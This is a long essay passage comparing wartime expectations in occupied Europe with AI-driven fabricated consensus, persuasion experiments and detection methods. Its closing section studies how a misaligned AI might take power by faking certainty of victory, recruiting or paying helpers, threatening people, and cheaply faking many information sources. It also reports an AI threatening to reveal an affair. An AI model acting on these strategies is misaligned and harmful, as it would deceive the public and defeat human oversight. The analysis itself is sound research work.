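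Expectations seem to have been just as high in France. On 17 September, nine days after the news from Italy, Joseph Darnand, the head of the Milice, and four other leading collaborators gave the German authorities a plan for restoring order. They wrote that the great majority of the French were still convinced that an American victory was very near, and that this conviction was making Germany's enemies much bolder, breaking up the collaborationist movements and destroying the authority of the state. They also thought that nine-tenths of the population were passive accomplices of the Resistance and might soon become active ones.

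This is the most direct statement about French forecasts from the time, and it comes from people who hated what they were reporting. They wanted German support for their plan, so they had a reason to describe an emergency. But the Germans had their own informants in France and could have spotted a wild exaggeration.

Some collaborators did not give up even though they expected to lose. Grémy writes that by early 1944 the collaborators understood that Germany would be beaten and that nearly everyone was against them. One estimate puts the number of collaborators that year at 250,000. In January the government set up courts martial to try resisters caught in the act, and in April somebody at a Milice training school wrote a slogan on the blackboard that began "Very few, against almost all". Waverers could still save themselves by changing sides, but men like Darnand had done too much for that,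 and they became more violent as defeat approached.

### Bonds, gold and paintings

People who buy a bond are betting that somebody will repay it, so its price should fall as the borrower looks more likely to lose a war. Unlike a diarist, a buyer who guesses wrong loses money.

Investors in Paris could buy older French government bonds, the 3 per cent *rentes*, which paid interest indefinitely, or new bonds issued by Vichy. Whoever governed France after the war would probably honour the old debt, but might refuse to pay the debts of a government that had collaborated. *The bond market and the legitimacy of Vichy France* (Oosterlinck, 2003) therefore uses the spread, the difference between the two bonds' returns, to measure what investors expected.

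To see how this works, suppose that a *rente* is worth 100 francs and that a Vichy bond is worth 100 if a later government honours it and 20 if it refuses. The Vichy bond should then sell for

100 − 80 × (chance that Vichy falls) × (chance that its successors refuse to pay).

If investors put both chances at 50 per cent, the price is 80 francs. Now suppose that Vichy's fall becomes much more likely, at 80 per cent, but that its opponents seem more reasonable about debts, so the chance of a refusal drops to 20 per cent. The price rises to about 87. The bond has gained value although the government that issued it is closer to collapse. (The numbers are invented.)

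This helps explain why Oosterlinck found that the sudden lasting changes in the spread matched political events better than the dates of major battles. Investors evidently cared a great deal about who would have the right to govern France. De Gaulle had declared as early as November 1940 that Vichy was not a legitimate government, which gave holders of its bonds reason to worry. The spread therefore reflects expectations about both the war and French politics, and the two are hard to separate.

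Vichy also controlled wages, prices and the banks to push savings into government bonds, according to *How Occupied France Financed its own Exploitation in World War II*. A rising bond price might therefore mean only that people had nowhere else to put their money. Comparing two kinds of government bond removes part of this problem, because the controls should have raised the price of both.

Sweden had no such controls. Waldenström and Frey studied the prices of government bonds on the Stockholm exchange from 1930 to 1948. Danish, Norwegian and Belgian bonds lost much of their value when Germany occupied those countries, and the battle of Stalingrad was a turning point in the prices. In Switzerland, German bonds fell sharply when the war began and again when the United States entered it in December 1941. They fell again in November 1942, when Soviet forces encircled the German Sixth Army,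 more than two months before it surrendered.

The fall in 1939 is doubtful evidence that Swiss investors expected Germany to lose. Any government at war may stop paying its foreign creditors, even if it is winning. The fall in November 1942 is more convincing, because Germany had been at war for three years by then and the main change was the situation on the Volga.

Traders in Stockholm and Zurich could read the news from both sides and had money at stake, so their prices suggest what a well-informed person would have concluded about the war, and when. The traders weren't living under occupation, so their prices can't show what a Norwegian or a Belgian thought, but they can serve as a benchmark. If people under German censorship reached the same conclusion at about the same time, censorship can't have distorted their view of the war very much.

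Gold prices are harder to interpret because a gold coin keeps its value whoever wins. People in Paris might have bought one because they expected years of German rule, feared fighting in the streets, or thought the franc would lose value either way. *Price formation on clandestine markets* (Gallais-Hamonno, Hoang and Oosterlinck, 2018) uses daily prices from the illegal gold market in occupied Paris and looks at trade with Switzerland, the penalties for dealing on the black market, and the premiums buyers paid for particular coins. All of these could change the price of gold even if nobody's expectations about the war had changed.

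Paintings look more promising, because the Nazis condemned much modern art as "degenerate", and buyers might have expected it to sell better once the Germans had gone. Oosterlinck (2014) found that the price of such works followed the rest of the French art market until June 1944, when it rose again while the general index slipped. The timing fits the Allied landing. But if most French people already expected an Allied victory in September 1943, as Darnand and his colleagues wrote, buyers looking for a bargain should have acted months earlier. Either buyers were less confident than that, or Nazi disapproval had lowered these prices too little in France to create a bargain.

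### Events at the front, radio and daily life

Expectations could have changed because of what happened at the front, what people heard on foreign radio, or what they experienced under occupation. Each explanation makes different predictions:

| Explanation | When expectations should change | Where they should change most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Events at the front | Soon after a major battle or landing | Everywhere, including neutral countries |
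| Foreign radio | When broadcasts expand, or when the occupier takes radios away | Where people can hear London well |
| Daily life under occupation | After requisitions, arrests and labour call-ups | Where German demands are heaviest |

The evidence best supports the predictions about events. After the Allies landed in North Africa on 8 November 1942, prefects in both zones of France reported that people were hoping again for an end to the war. Hopes rose in the same way after Italy surrendered in September 1943. Danish and German opinion also changed with events on the Russian front, although only the Germans were banned from listening to broadcasts from London. The main exception is the Paris bond market, where investors also had to consider politics.

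Very few people in occupied countries saw these events, though, and most had to hear about them, often from the BBC. The diarist learned of Italy's surrender from a hidden radio, nearly four months after the Germans had ordered the Dutch to hand in their radios. His hopes therefore fit the second explanation as well as the first.

One way to separate them is to ask what would have happened without the radio. The Germans could not have hidden their main European ally's surrender for long, so people in that street would probably have heard within days. Stalingrad was easier to hide. The German media said nothing about the trapped army for so long that a person with only German sources could have been about two months behind the Swiss investors. The false announcement of victory in October 1941 remained believable for about as long.

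These are only two cases, but they suggest that controlling the news could delay a change in expectations by weeks or a couple of months. Foreign radio shortened that delay, and even without it, rumours and soldiers' letters got through.

The radio explanation fits the other evidence less well. If London's broadcasts had been the main source of people's confidence, Dutch expectations should have fallen after May 1943, when most households lost their radios. Yet in September the people in that diarist's street were, if anything, far too hopeful. Good reception could explain why Normandy and Brittany led the way in 1940, but people there also saw British aircraft overhead and lived among German troops preparing to invade England, so we would expect them to lead under any of the explanations.

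Daily life better explains what people wanted and did. The report of October 1940 had already linked support for Britain to hostility towards the Germans. In the summer of 1941, while British and Vichy troops were fighting each other in Syria, prefects reported that most of the French still blamed Germany for their problems. Courtois argues that Radio Paris might have made the idea of a united Europe more attractive if Germany had treated France less harshly. Courtois also thinks that propaganda in general can strengthen existing attitudes but can't reverse them, and that it works less well when it comes from abroad.

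The Dutch strike of 1943 shows how quickly a grievance could lead people to strike. On 29 April the Germans announced that 300,000 former Dutch soldiers would have to return to captivity as prisoners of war. *Een gistend land* describes Nieuw-Buinen, a village of glassworkers and farmers with just under 4,000 inhabitants, where people rarely protested. Many of them stopped work the next day, along with much of the country. Stalingrad may have made people more willing to strike, but the German order, rather than any battle, explains why they did so then.

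Everyday grievances could also crowd out the war. Extracts from the prefects' reports that the Ministère du Travail, the French labour ministry, has published show that in January 1942 people were upset about plans to close factories. The United States had entered the war the month before. (The extracts come from the section on industry, so they would dwell on factories whatever else people were talking about.)

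In France, the effects of grievances and battles on opinion are often impossible to separate because the events came so close together. German troops marched into the unoccupied zone on 11 November 1942, three days after the Allied landings in North Africa. Grémy regards that occupation as the turning point in French attitudes to collaboration. The law that sent young men to work in Germany followed on 17 February 1943, fifteen days after the German surrender at Stalingrad. It drove many of them to join resistance groups in the hills. Some of them must also have noticed by then that Germany might lose, and it is difficult to say whether that or the law influenced them more.

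People also saw evidence about the war in their daily lives, which censors could not remove. On 18 December 1943, a diarist in DBNL's *Dagboekfragmenten 1940-1945* described a week of sawing, hammering and carrying furniture because the Luftwaffe wanted people's houses in Velp. Two old ladies had just settled in elsewhere when the Luftwaffe left in a hurry. Other units were leaving the diarist's own district too, and the diarist wondered whether this was part of a large redeployment. This was weak evidence, since armies move for many reasons.

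### Liberation expected too soon

The same diarist wrote that friends had been very low since the previous winter and missed their lively former cultural life. The diarist also mentions police raids in nearby Haarlem in the same entry, which would be enough to explain their mood. But after the excitement of September, many Dutch people also had to get used to a fourth winter of occupation.

People could expect victory without knowing when it would come. From the summer of 1943 practically everyone in France, including the Germans, correctly expected the Allies to land in the north. But for months people kept predicting that the landing would come within weeks or even days, and Grémy quotes a historian who describes them alternating between hope and despair. People had also been disappointed in August 1942, when the raid on Dieppe failed. Morale sank again that November, soon after the North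 African landings, partly because the Germans had occupied the rest of France.

Misjudging when the war would end could be as dangerous as misjudging who would win. Suppose a family agrees to hide someone, and the police have a 2 per cent chance of finding the hiding place in any month. The family's risk of discovery is 2 per cent if the war ends in a month, as Wijnand expected, but about 33 per cent if it lasts another twenty months. The family can't easily send the person away once it realises its mistake.

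Expecting an early liberation could also make people more cautious. Someone who thinks the Allies will arrive next month has a good reason to stay indoors until they do. But anyone hoping for the rewards Kuran describes would have to join in time to earn them. Darnand and his colleagues thought hope was making people bolder, but there is no good evidence of how many people it persuaded to wait.

The landing brought heavy losses. Between 16 June and 3 July 1944, Barioux's interviewers asked people whether they were glad, despite the destruction and the victims, that the liberation of Europe had begun with France. Seventy per cent said yes and 30 per cent said no. People in the ruins of Normandy might have answered differently, but Barioux had no interviewers there.

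Some resisters took the landing to mean that they would be liberated within days. On the Vercors, a mountain plateau near Grenoble, they gathered openly and hoped that Allied troops would join them. The Germans crushed them on 23 July, about a month before the Allies reached Grenoble.

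## Experiments and campaigns in which AI made opinions look widespread

Barioux worried in 1944 about the influence of a real majority, but inventing one was difficult then. German announcers could tell South Africans that crowds had cheered Quisling, but they could not produce thousands of Norwegians to chat with their neighbours every day and mention having been there. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can write in as many voices as an operator wants, keep track of what each has said and reply to anyone who answers.

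### Swarms and fabricated consensus

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes what an operator might build from this. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents (programs that choose and carry out their own steps towards a goal) with lasting identities and memories. The agents pursue shared aims while varying what they say, adjust as people respond, can work on several platforms and need little human supervision.

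One of their main worries is fabricated consensus, a false appearance that many independent people hold a view. *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026), from UBC, the Canadian university where one of them works, calls it "the illusion that everyone agrees". The agents would join separate communities, talk in the style of each, and gradually introduce the operator's view and praise it. Someone who met the same opinion in a football forum, a parents' group and the comments under a news story would probably conclude that it was common. This second-order belief could change what the person did even if their own opinion stayed the same.

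An AI with memory can keep up a year of ordinary conversation on an account, which makes the account look like a person's. It also needs a distinct voice for each account, because readers who notice that the posts are alike will stop counting them as separate people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker thinks it equally likely that 30 per cent or 70 per cent of the city's workers expect a strike to fail. The worker then reads posts by five strangers, who all expect it to fail. If the strangers are independent, the worker should now be about 99 per cent sure that the higher figure is right. If one operator runs all five accounts and would have posted the same thing anyway, the worker should still be at 50 per cent.

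Knowing about swarms also makes real people's posts less convincing. If the worker thinks there is an even chance that one operator runs all five accounts, the posts should raise the estimate only to about 54 per cent, even if all five are real people. The German Vs of 1941 similarly cast doubt on the resistance's Vs. Schroeder and colleagues point out that some operators might even welcome exposure, because it spreads doubt about everybody.

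Much of this is a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues call the harms they describe conditional, and think they are likelier where platforms reward engagement and do little to check who is posting. In a later paper on Africa, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, write that the components are already emerging but that fully autonomous swarms are "not yet proven to be widely deployed". They separate four levels of automation:

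| Level | What the AI does | Who directs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assisted content | Writes, translates and varies messages | People |
| Coordinated personas | Keeps up different characters on many accounts | Mostly people |
| Adaptive campaign | Changes messages and targets according to the response | People, with less supervision |
| Goal-revising swarm | Changes its own intermediate goals and reassigns tasks | Mostly the agents |

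They treat the last level as speculative. They expect campaigns that combine people and AI to come first, because people can supply local knowledge, established accounts and their followers' trust.

### Persuasion in a single conversation

The largest experiments have tested the simpler question of whether one chatbot can persuade one person. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. They instructed 19 language models to argue for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues, in conversations averaging nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. On average across versions of the experiment, they moved 9.4 points further towards the chatbot's position than people who had no such conversation.

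The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 for those who initially disagreed. When they contacted some participants again a month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained.

Chatbots persuaded best when they made many factual claims. In the researchers' checks, 81 per cent of all claims were rated accurate, but in the most persuasive settings nearly 30 per cent were inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors were probably a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly.

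Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point, which is some evidence against the fear that swarms would gain much from personal targeting. However, they did not tailor the speaker's apparent identity, which may matter more in a crowd.

People's choice of candidate was harder to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) discusses an experiment led by Hause Lin in which more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that remained a month later. Political advertising typically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Lin's team ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland, with about 1,500 and 2,100 participants, and Scientific American describes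 those results as even more striking. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones. The experiments measured which candidate people wanted, so they don't show whether a chatbot can change who people expect to win.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. They recruited 14,779 British adults. Compared with people who had talked to a chatbot about something neutral, those urged to sign were 12.8 percentage points more likely to do so in the first study and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

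Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause, while most of the changes of opinion were among people who did not. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were no better than the others at getting signatures. So a chatbot can move sympathisers to act without changing what they think or showing them that others are acting too. Signing took only a name and an email address, however, and a person deciding whether to hide a fugitive risks far more. The chatbots always argued for taking part, so the experiment did not test whether they could talk supporters out of acting, as someone trying to weaken an opposition would want to do.

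### Eight weeks of quiet argument

All these researchers paid people to discuss politics with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when nobody arranges the conversation. They built a chatbot service with the features of commercial ones and, after four weeks of ordinary use, randomly divided 3,160 American voters into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

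The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. At the end of the study, some participants who had been using an ordinary chatbot had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues calculated that in a referendum the hidden persuasion would have shifted about 1 per cent of votes and the open conversation 21 per cent.

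The service ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. In a separate test, one conversation with Claude moved opinions on basic income by about 0.8 standard deviations, so a weak model does not explain the difference.

The main difficulty was exposing participants to the arguments. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly every treated participant to come across an argument about basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added economic news and topic suggestions to the service, but 40 per cent still never came across one. The arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Participants whose conversations offered more openings for these arguments encountered more of them but were no more persuaded.

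Although the instructions were restrained, people also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than other participants rated theirs, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. This could weaken the persuasion. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that chatbots persuade less when people think they are politically biased. A much more obvious case came in May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Newspapers soon reported it.

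A swarm would not face quite the same obstacle, because its agents could comment on a news story without waiting for someone to raise the subject. People would still have to see the comments and take them in, though, and a comment read in passing is more like the brief mentions in this experiment than like a nine-minute argument. But a comment might only need to convince people that somebody else holds the view.

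### Experiments on what people think others believe

Experiments on whether AI agents can change people's beliefs about other people are fewer and much smaller. The effect is older than chatbots. PsyPost's *Comment threads can influence climate change attitudes by altering perceived consensus* reports an experiment by the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues, who showed people a blog post followed by supportive or critical comments. Supportive comments made people think more readers agreed with the post, which made them more likely to agree with it themselves. The comments directly affected beliefs about the climate only among people who read the thread carefully.

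Feng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change*, come closest to testing this with AI. They put each of 29 people into a group chat with five AI agents, who discussed giving money to a children's charity. The agents resembled some participants in ethnicity, gender, age and occupation, but not others. Participants could give up to $5 of their payment. Those with similar agents raised their average donation from $0.23 to $1.04, and those with dissimilar ones from $0.16 to $0.38. People with similar agents also felt more pressure to give and thought more strongly that giving was normal in the group. One participant said afterwards, "I felt if others are doing it, I should do the same," although all the participants knew that the agents were not people.

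In this pilot study, the agents gave reasons for donating as well as an example to follow. There was no comparison group in which only one agent gave the same reasons, so we can't tell how much the apparent majority mattered. The questions about what was normal were also about the chat group, whose members the participants had just seen agree with one another. Feng and colleagues did not find out whether the chat changed anyone's idea of how many real people give to charity.

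Other experiments have put people among AI agents but did not mainly measure what people thought others believed. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants discussed a topic with three agents. In one version, one agent disagreed with the participant at first, and the other two joined it one by one. This is a good imitation of an opinion gaining support, but participants recorded their own opinions and confidence, not how they thought other people would answer. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), groups drawn from 127 people at Chinese universities had to agree on shared descriptions. AI agents made up as much as 75 per cent of some groups, though only six people were in groups with that proportion.

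Ming Yin, a researcher at Purdue University, and her co-authors had bots comment under news stories, casting doubt on true ones and supporting false ones. The comments made people worse at telling true news from false and discouraged them from sharing real news. This is the most relevant of these results to an occupied town, where fewer people might pass on a news-sheet if everyone around them seemed to think it was lies. But the comments may have discouraged sharing simply by persuading people that the stories were false.

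People can also ask chatbots to predict events. In an experiment with 1,500 participants, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave people a chatbot's advice on 30 kinds of decision, including forecasting the stock market and contributing to a shared fund. The chatbot tended to support what each person was already inclined to do, yet its advice brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations on average. If millions of people asked the same few chatbots who was going to win an election, their forecasts might converge too. This convergence would not necessarily be a problem, because the advice made people more accurate in the tasks with a correct answer.

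None of these experiments set out to change which side people expected to win.

An AI tool can also give readers a distorted idea of what people think even when every post they see comes from a real person. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute recreated a feature of the social network X in which Grok explains posts. The explanations were more supportive of posts against abortion than of posts for abortion rights, and the researchers traced the imbalance to a single instruction to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary". They used simulations to study how small shifts of this kind would spread through a network, so the effect on public opinion remains a forecast.

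### Campaigns outside the laboratory

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Willison writes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the team used dozens of accounts and had people check each reply before posting it. According to Dataconomy, replies tailored to the person succeeded 18 per cent of the time, which put them in the top 1 per cent of the forum's users, and nobody in the forum reported the accounts as suspicious.

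The moderators were furious when they found out. The experiment shows that AI accounts could pass as people for four months in a busy, well-run community. It is weaker evidence about persuasion, because people go to that forum prepared to change their minds. The aim was also to win individual arguments rather than to make a view look popular.

Governments and their supporters have also used AI. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite research on a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, with no loss of credibility detected in a survey experiment. AI therefore made propaganda easier to produce without making it obviously worse, but we can't tell from this finding how many people read the articles or believed them. They also mention a network on X that used AI to support the government of Rwanda.

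Researchers who have looked at the reach of these campaigns have often found it small. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites, but few people visit them. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues think the articles are mainly meant to be collected as training text for language models, so that chatbots will later repeat the network's claims. If that worked, a campaign with few readers could still influence what trusted chatbots tell millions of people.

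The best-measured example predates chatbots. During the 2016 American election, employees of Russia's Internet Research Agency posed as Americans on Twitter. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the agency's content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that relying on human staff limited how much the agency could post and how quickly it could learn from mistakes, and that AI could remove those limits.

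They may be right about the costs, but more posts would not help much if the same small group of users saw them all. The agency also wanted to spread distrust as well as persuade. A null result for opinions and turnout does not show whether the posts changed what people thought other Americans believed, which is the most important question about fabricated consensus.

### Detection and proof of origin

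Platforms usually find fake accounts by looking for ones that are too similar, such as those that post the same text or are active at the same times. Well-made AI personas differ in both respects. The Conversation (2026) describes fox8, a network of AI-run accounts, and reports that existing detection models fail against advanced AI agents. Operators can also imitate a genuine grassroots movement, whose members often post similar things at the same time. A detector strict enough to catch the imitation might therefore silence the real movement.

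Ordinary users do not reliably detect bots either. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), 51 per cent of people in small online networks that included a bot said afterwards that they had come across one, as did 22 per cent of the control group. The bot promoted accurate beliefs, and it influenced people even though about half of them reported noticing a bot.

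Telling people that AI wrote a message doesn't seem to make it much less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy and varied what they said about its author. The messages moved people's views by almost 10 points whatever the label, although Hedrih (2026) notes in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* that most participants believed the labels.

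An argument can be sound whoever wrote it, so readers are not necessarily irrational if they still find it persuasive after seeing a label that says an AI wrote it. But once readers learn that one operator runs fifty accounts, the accounts are no longer evidence of what fifty people think. Labels might therefore work better against fabricated consensus than against persuasion. Feng and colleagues' pilot study suggests that they might still not be enough, because its participants felt pressure from agents they knew to be artificial.

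Proof of origin would address the problem more directly. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues favour cryptographic methods that let people show they are human without giving their names. They admit that many people have no identity documents, that thieves can take over verified accounts, and that dissidents depend on anonymity. Verification also shows only that a person holds the account, so it would not detect the mixed campaigns that Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect, in which real people would post AI-written messages from their own accounts.

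Hidden persuasion by a chatbot is easier to catch than a swarm. Velez and colleagues point out that the persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot says, so outsiders can regularly ask the chatbot the same questions and see whether its answers become more political.

Fake personas are hardest to detect in languages with little training data, including many African ones. Language models make more mistakes in these languages, which can expose a fake persona, but so does the software that platforms use to find them. Removing the accounts may not be enough either. During Uganda's 2021 election, Facebook suspended accounts linked to the government for posing as independent users, and Ugandans then lost access to Facebook.

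## How a misaligned AI might make its victory look certain

So far, people have directed the campaigns that used AI to make opinions look widespread. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject, might use the same methods for its own ends. If it were trying to take power and needed help, it would have a reason to convince people that it would win no matter what they did.

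No AI is known to have tried to make its victory look certain. The argument that one might rests on imagined scenarios and on theories about human coups and alliances. Those theories can be partly tested against the evidence from occupied Europe.

### Why an AI might want human allies

A powerful enough AI might not need human allies. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems could literally defeat humanity, by killing, enslaving or confining everyone rather than subtly manipulating people. Allies would matter more to a weaker AI running on computers that people own, power and can switch off.

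Some published scenarios include human helpers. Clymer (2025), in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years*, imagines an AI called U3 that uses fabricated intelligence to start a war between major powers and releases engineered diseases. It then outpaces what is left of human governments from hidden industrial bases, with the help of people it has recruited. The Cognitive Revolution's *Blueprint for AI Armageddon* calls the story fictional yet plausible. A story like this can show how an AI might use collaborators, but not how likely that is.

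Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-enabled coups* is about people who use AI to seize power. It warns that advanced AI could replace the soldiers and civil servants on whom even dictators depend. In a comment on the LessWrong copy, a reader argued that anyone who attempted such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves. The plotter would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup and would have few people left to keep it in check. The AI's most useful ally would then be someone who expected to win personally.

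An AI could also pay people to help it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes how an AI agent with a credit card and access to a website for hiring workers could employ people to help with crimes, and persuade those who hesitated. It also cites an experiment in which an AI threatened to reveal a user's affair. A courier who is paid to deliver a parcel doesn't need to believe that the AI will win. A reputation for being unbeatable would be more useful if the AI needed people to take large risks, or needed many people to stop resisting at once.

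### The argument, and what counts as a false impression

The argument that an AI could gain from a false impression of inevitable victory has four premises:

1. Some people would side with an AI that they expected to win.
2. An AI could raise that expectation above what the evidence supports.
3. People whose expectation had risen would help the AI, and not just give up.
4. The expectation would last long enough to matter.

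An AI that was likely to win could get the same help by telling the truth. German announcers did this in June 1940, when most of what they said about the collapse of France was accurate. The second premise concerns only an AI whose chances are worse than people think.

Some claims are false when someone makes them but come true because people believe them. AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) describes an example from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers do not want to fight the rest of their own army, so each tries to be on the winning side. A plotter's main task is therefore to create a shared belief that the coup has already succeeded. Plotters seize the radio station and announce that the senior generals support them, keeping the claim believable. When nobody contradicts them, the claim looks true. Plotters have also called the senior commanders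 to a meeting and told them that everyone present had agreed to the coup, and nobody objected.

Suppose that 10 of an army's 100 commanders support a coup, and each of the other 90 will go along with it if they expect at least 60 commanders to do so. If the plotters falsely announce that 70 are with them and the others believe it, all 100 will go along, 30 more than the plotters claimed.

Otto Dietrich's announcement of October 1941 could not come true by being believed, because the Soviet armies were still on the road to Moscow whatever people in Paris thought. An AI's attempt to take power would resemble a coup if people could stop it by acting together but each thought the others had given in. It would be more like the war if weapons and factories decided the outcome regardless of what people believed. The wartime evidence is a better guide to the second case.

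### Joining the likely winner

In June 1940 Mussolini declared war on a France that was already collapsing. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, argues that Mussolini mainly wanted a share of the spoils rather than protection from Germany. In international relations, joining the stronger side is called bandwagoning. Schweller thinks governments do it often, usually in the hope of gain. Bavaria and Baden, for example, joined Napoleon for territory.

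Ordinary people in occupied Europe showed less sign of this. Within months of their army's defeat, most people in occupied France wanted Britain to win. Even the estimate of 250,000 French collaborators in 1944 is less than 1 per cent of the population, and by then many of them expected Germany to lose. The first premise requires only that some people behave this way, and some certainly did during the war, but most of them had something to gain or already sympathised with the Germans.

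They also had to trust the winner to reward them. Walt (1985) pointed out in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* that joining a dominant power means "placing one's trust in its continued benevolence". By the earlier rule for joining the resistance, with a gain of 10 and a harm of 3, a person would help an AI once they put its chance of winning above 30 per cent. If they think there is only an even chance that it will keep its promises, the gain is worth 5 and the threshold rises to 60 per cent. If they think the chance is one in four, the gain is worth 2.5, which is less than the harm, so they should refuse even if the AI is certain to win.

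Past conquerors give people reason to suspect that an AI would turn on its helpers. Schweller notes that Napoleon created the coalition that defeated him by attacking his own allies, and that Hitler did something similar by invading the Soviet Union. An AI could build some trust by paying helpers promptly for small jobs. It could also threaten people who stayed out, which would make joining look safer even to someone who didn't trust it, but it would need the means to carry out the threat.

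If an AI says it is certain to win, people may also wonder why it needs their help. Schweller's account of Hitler's diplomacy suggests that a leader who is already stronger than the opposition may only need smaller powers to stay out of the opposing coalition. Hitler let several countries take territory for this reason. An AI that was ahead might likewise pay people not to join its opponents.

Some people might side with an AI without expecting it to win. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* leans towards the view that a takeover by AI would be less bad than one by a small group of people, partly because today's AI systems seem kinder than humans. Someone who preferred an AI winner for this reason might help an AI even if its prospects were poor.

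### When people discount propaganda and when they can't

German propagandists several times raised expectations beyond what the evidence supported, but each time they exaggerated something real, such as the encirclements of 1941 or the V1. This suggests that an AI would find it easier to exaggerate a visible success, such as breaking into a government's computers, than to invent one. None of the experiments with chatbots tested this.

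People who know propaganda is biased can allow for it, as many Germans did by 1943. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (2013), by the economist Chris Edmond, examines how far this protects them. In its model, citizens can overthrow a government only if enough of them take part. They are unsure how strong the government is, but they know it can spend resources to make itself look stronger.

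A much simplified example shows how propaganda can still protect the government. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be weak, middling or strong. People acting together could defeat a weak or middling AI but not a strong one, and they will act only if they think their chance of success is above 60 per cent. If everyone can see how strong the AI is, they will act against a middling one and win.

Now suppose that a middling AI has the resources to fake the signs of great strength, but a weak one doesn't. People who see those signs know that they may be fake, so they put the chance that the AI is only middling, and that they would succeed against it, at 50 per cent. They discount the evidence correctly, since they would put their chance of success at zero if they took the signs at face value. But 50 per cent is still too low for them to act, so the middling AI survives.

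Edmond found that, for a fixed number of sources, the government is harder to overthrow if each source is precise enough. People rely more on a source they know to be precise, so their beliefs shift further when somebody has tampered with it. Radio Stuttgart's exact facts about the French army probably had a similar effect on listeners.

Adding more sources has the opposite effect, because the government has to spend resources manipulating each one. This makes the government easier to overthrow, unless there are strong economies of scale in controlling information. Suppose that survival is worth 5 units of resources to the AI and that faking one source takes 1 unit. The AI will fake three sources but not ten, because ten would take twice what survival is worth. If the first fake takes 1 unit and each further one takes only 0.2, faking ten takes 2.8 units, so the AI will do it.

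This part of Edmond's result bears most directly on AI. German propagandists had to staff a station in every language and jam the BBC town by town, whereas a language model can write a thousand messages with little more work than it takes to design the first. Having many websites and accounts to consult might therefore offer little protection, because one AI could easily produce them all. A visit to a power station that the AI has supposedly captured would be much harder to fake.

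### Help, compliance and resignation

People who believe resistance is hopeless usually stop resisting, but that is far from helping the other side. Most people under German occupation went to work and waited. Huang's experiment measured how willing people were to protest, but not whether propaganda made them more willing to serve the government. So if the third premise means that large numbers of people would actively help, it has the least support of the four.

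But an AI might not need many active supporters. In the AXRP interview, Davidson explains how a tenth of an army could succeed in a coup even if most of the rest opposed it. The plotters would have to take the important buildings and silence the commanders, so that the other soldiers didn't know what their comrades thought. Davidson thinks secret control of about a tenth of a country's AI systems could also be enough, if the remaining systems did nothing in a constitutional crisis. An AI might then supply the active minority itself and need people only to do nothing.

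Staying in power is harder than taking it. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power to a more democratic one, because it could not run the country without the rest of society. The Germans likewise depended on Belgian clerks and Dutch railwaymen, most of whom reluctantly kept working. Davidson expects advanced AI to weaken this check on rulers by doing the work itself.

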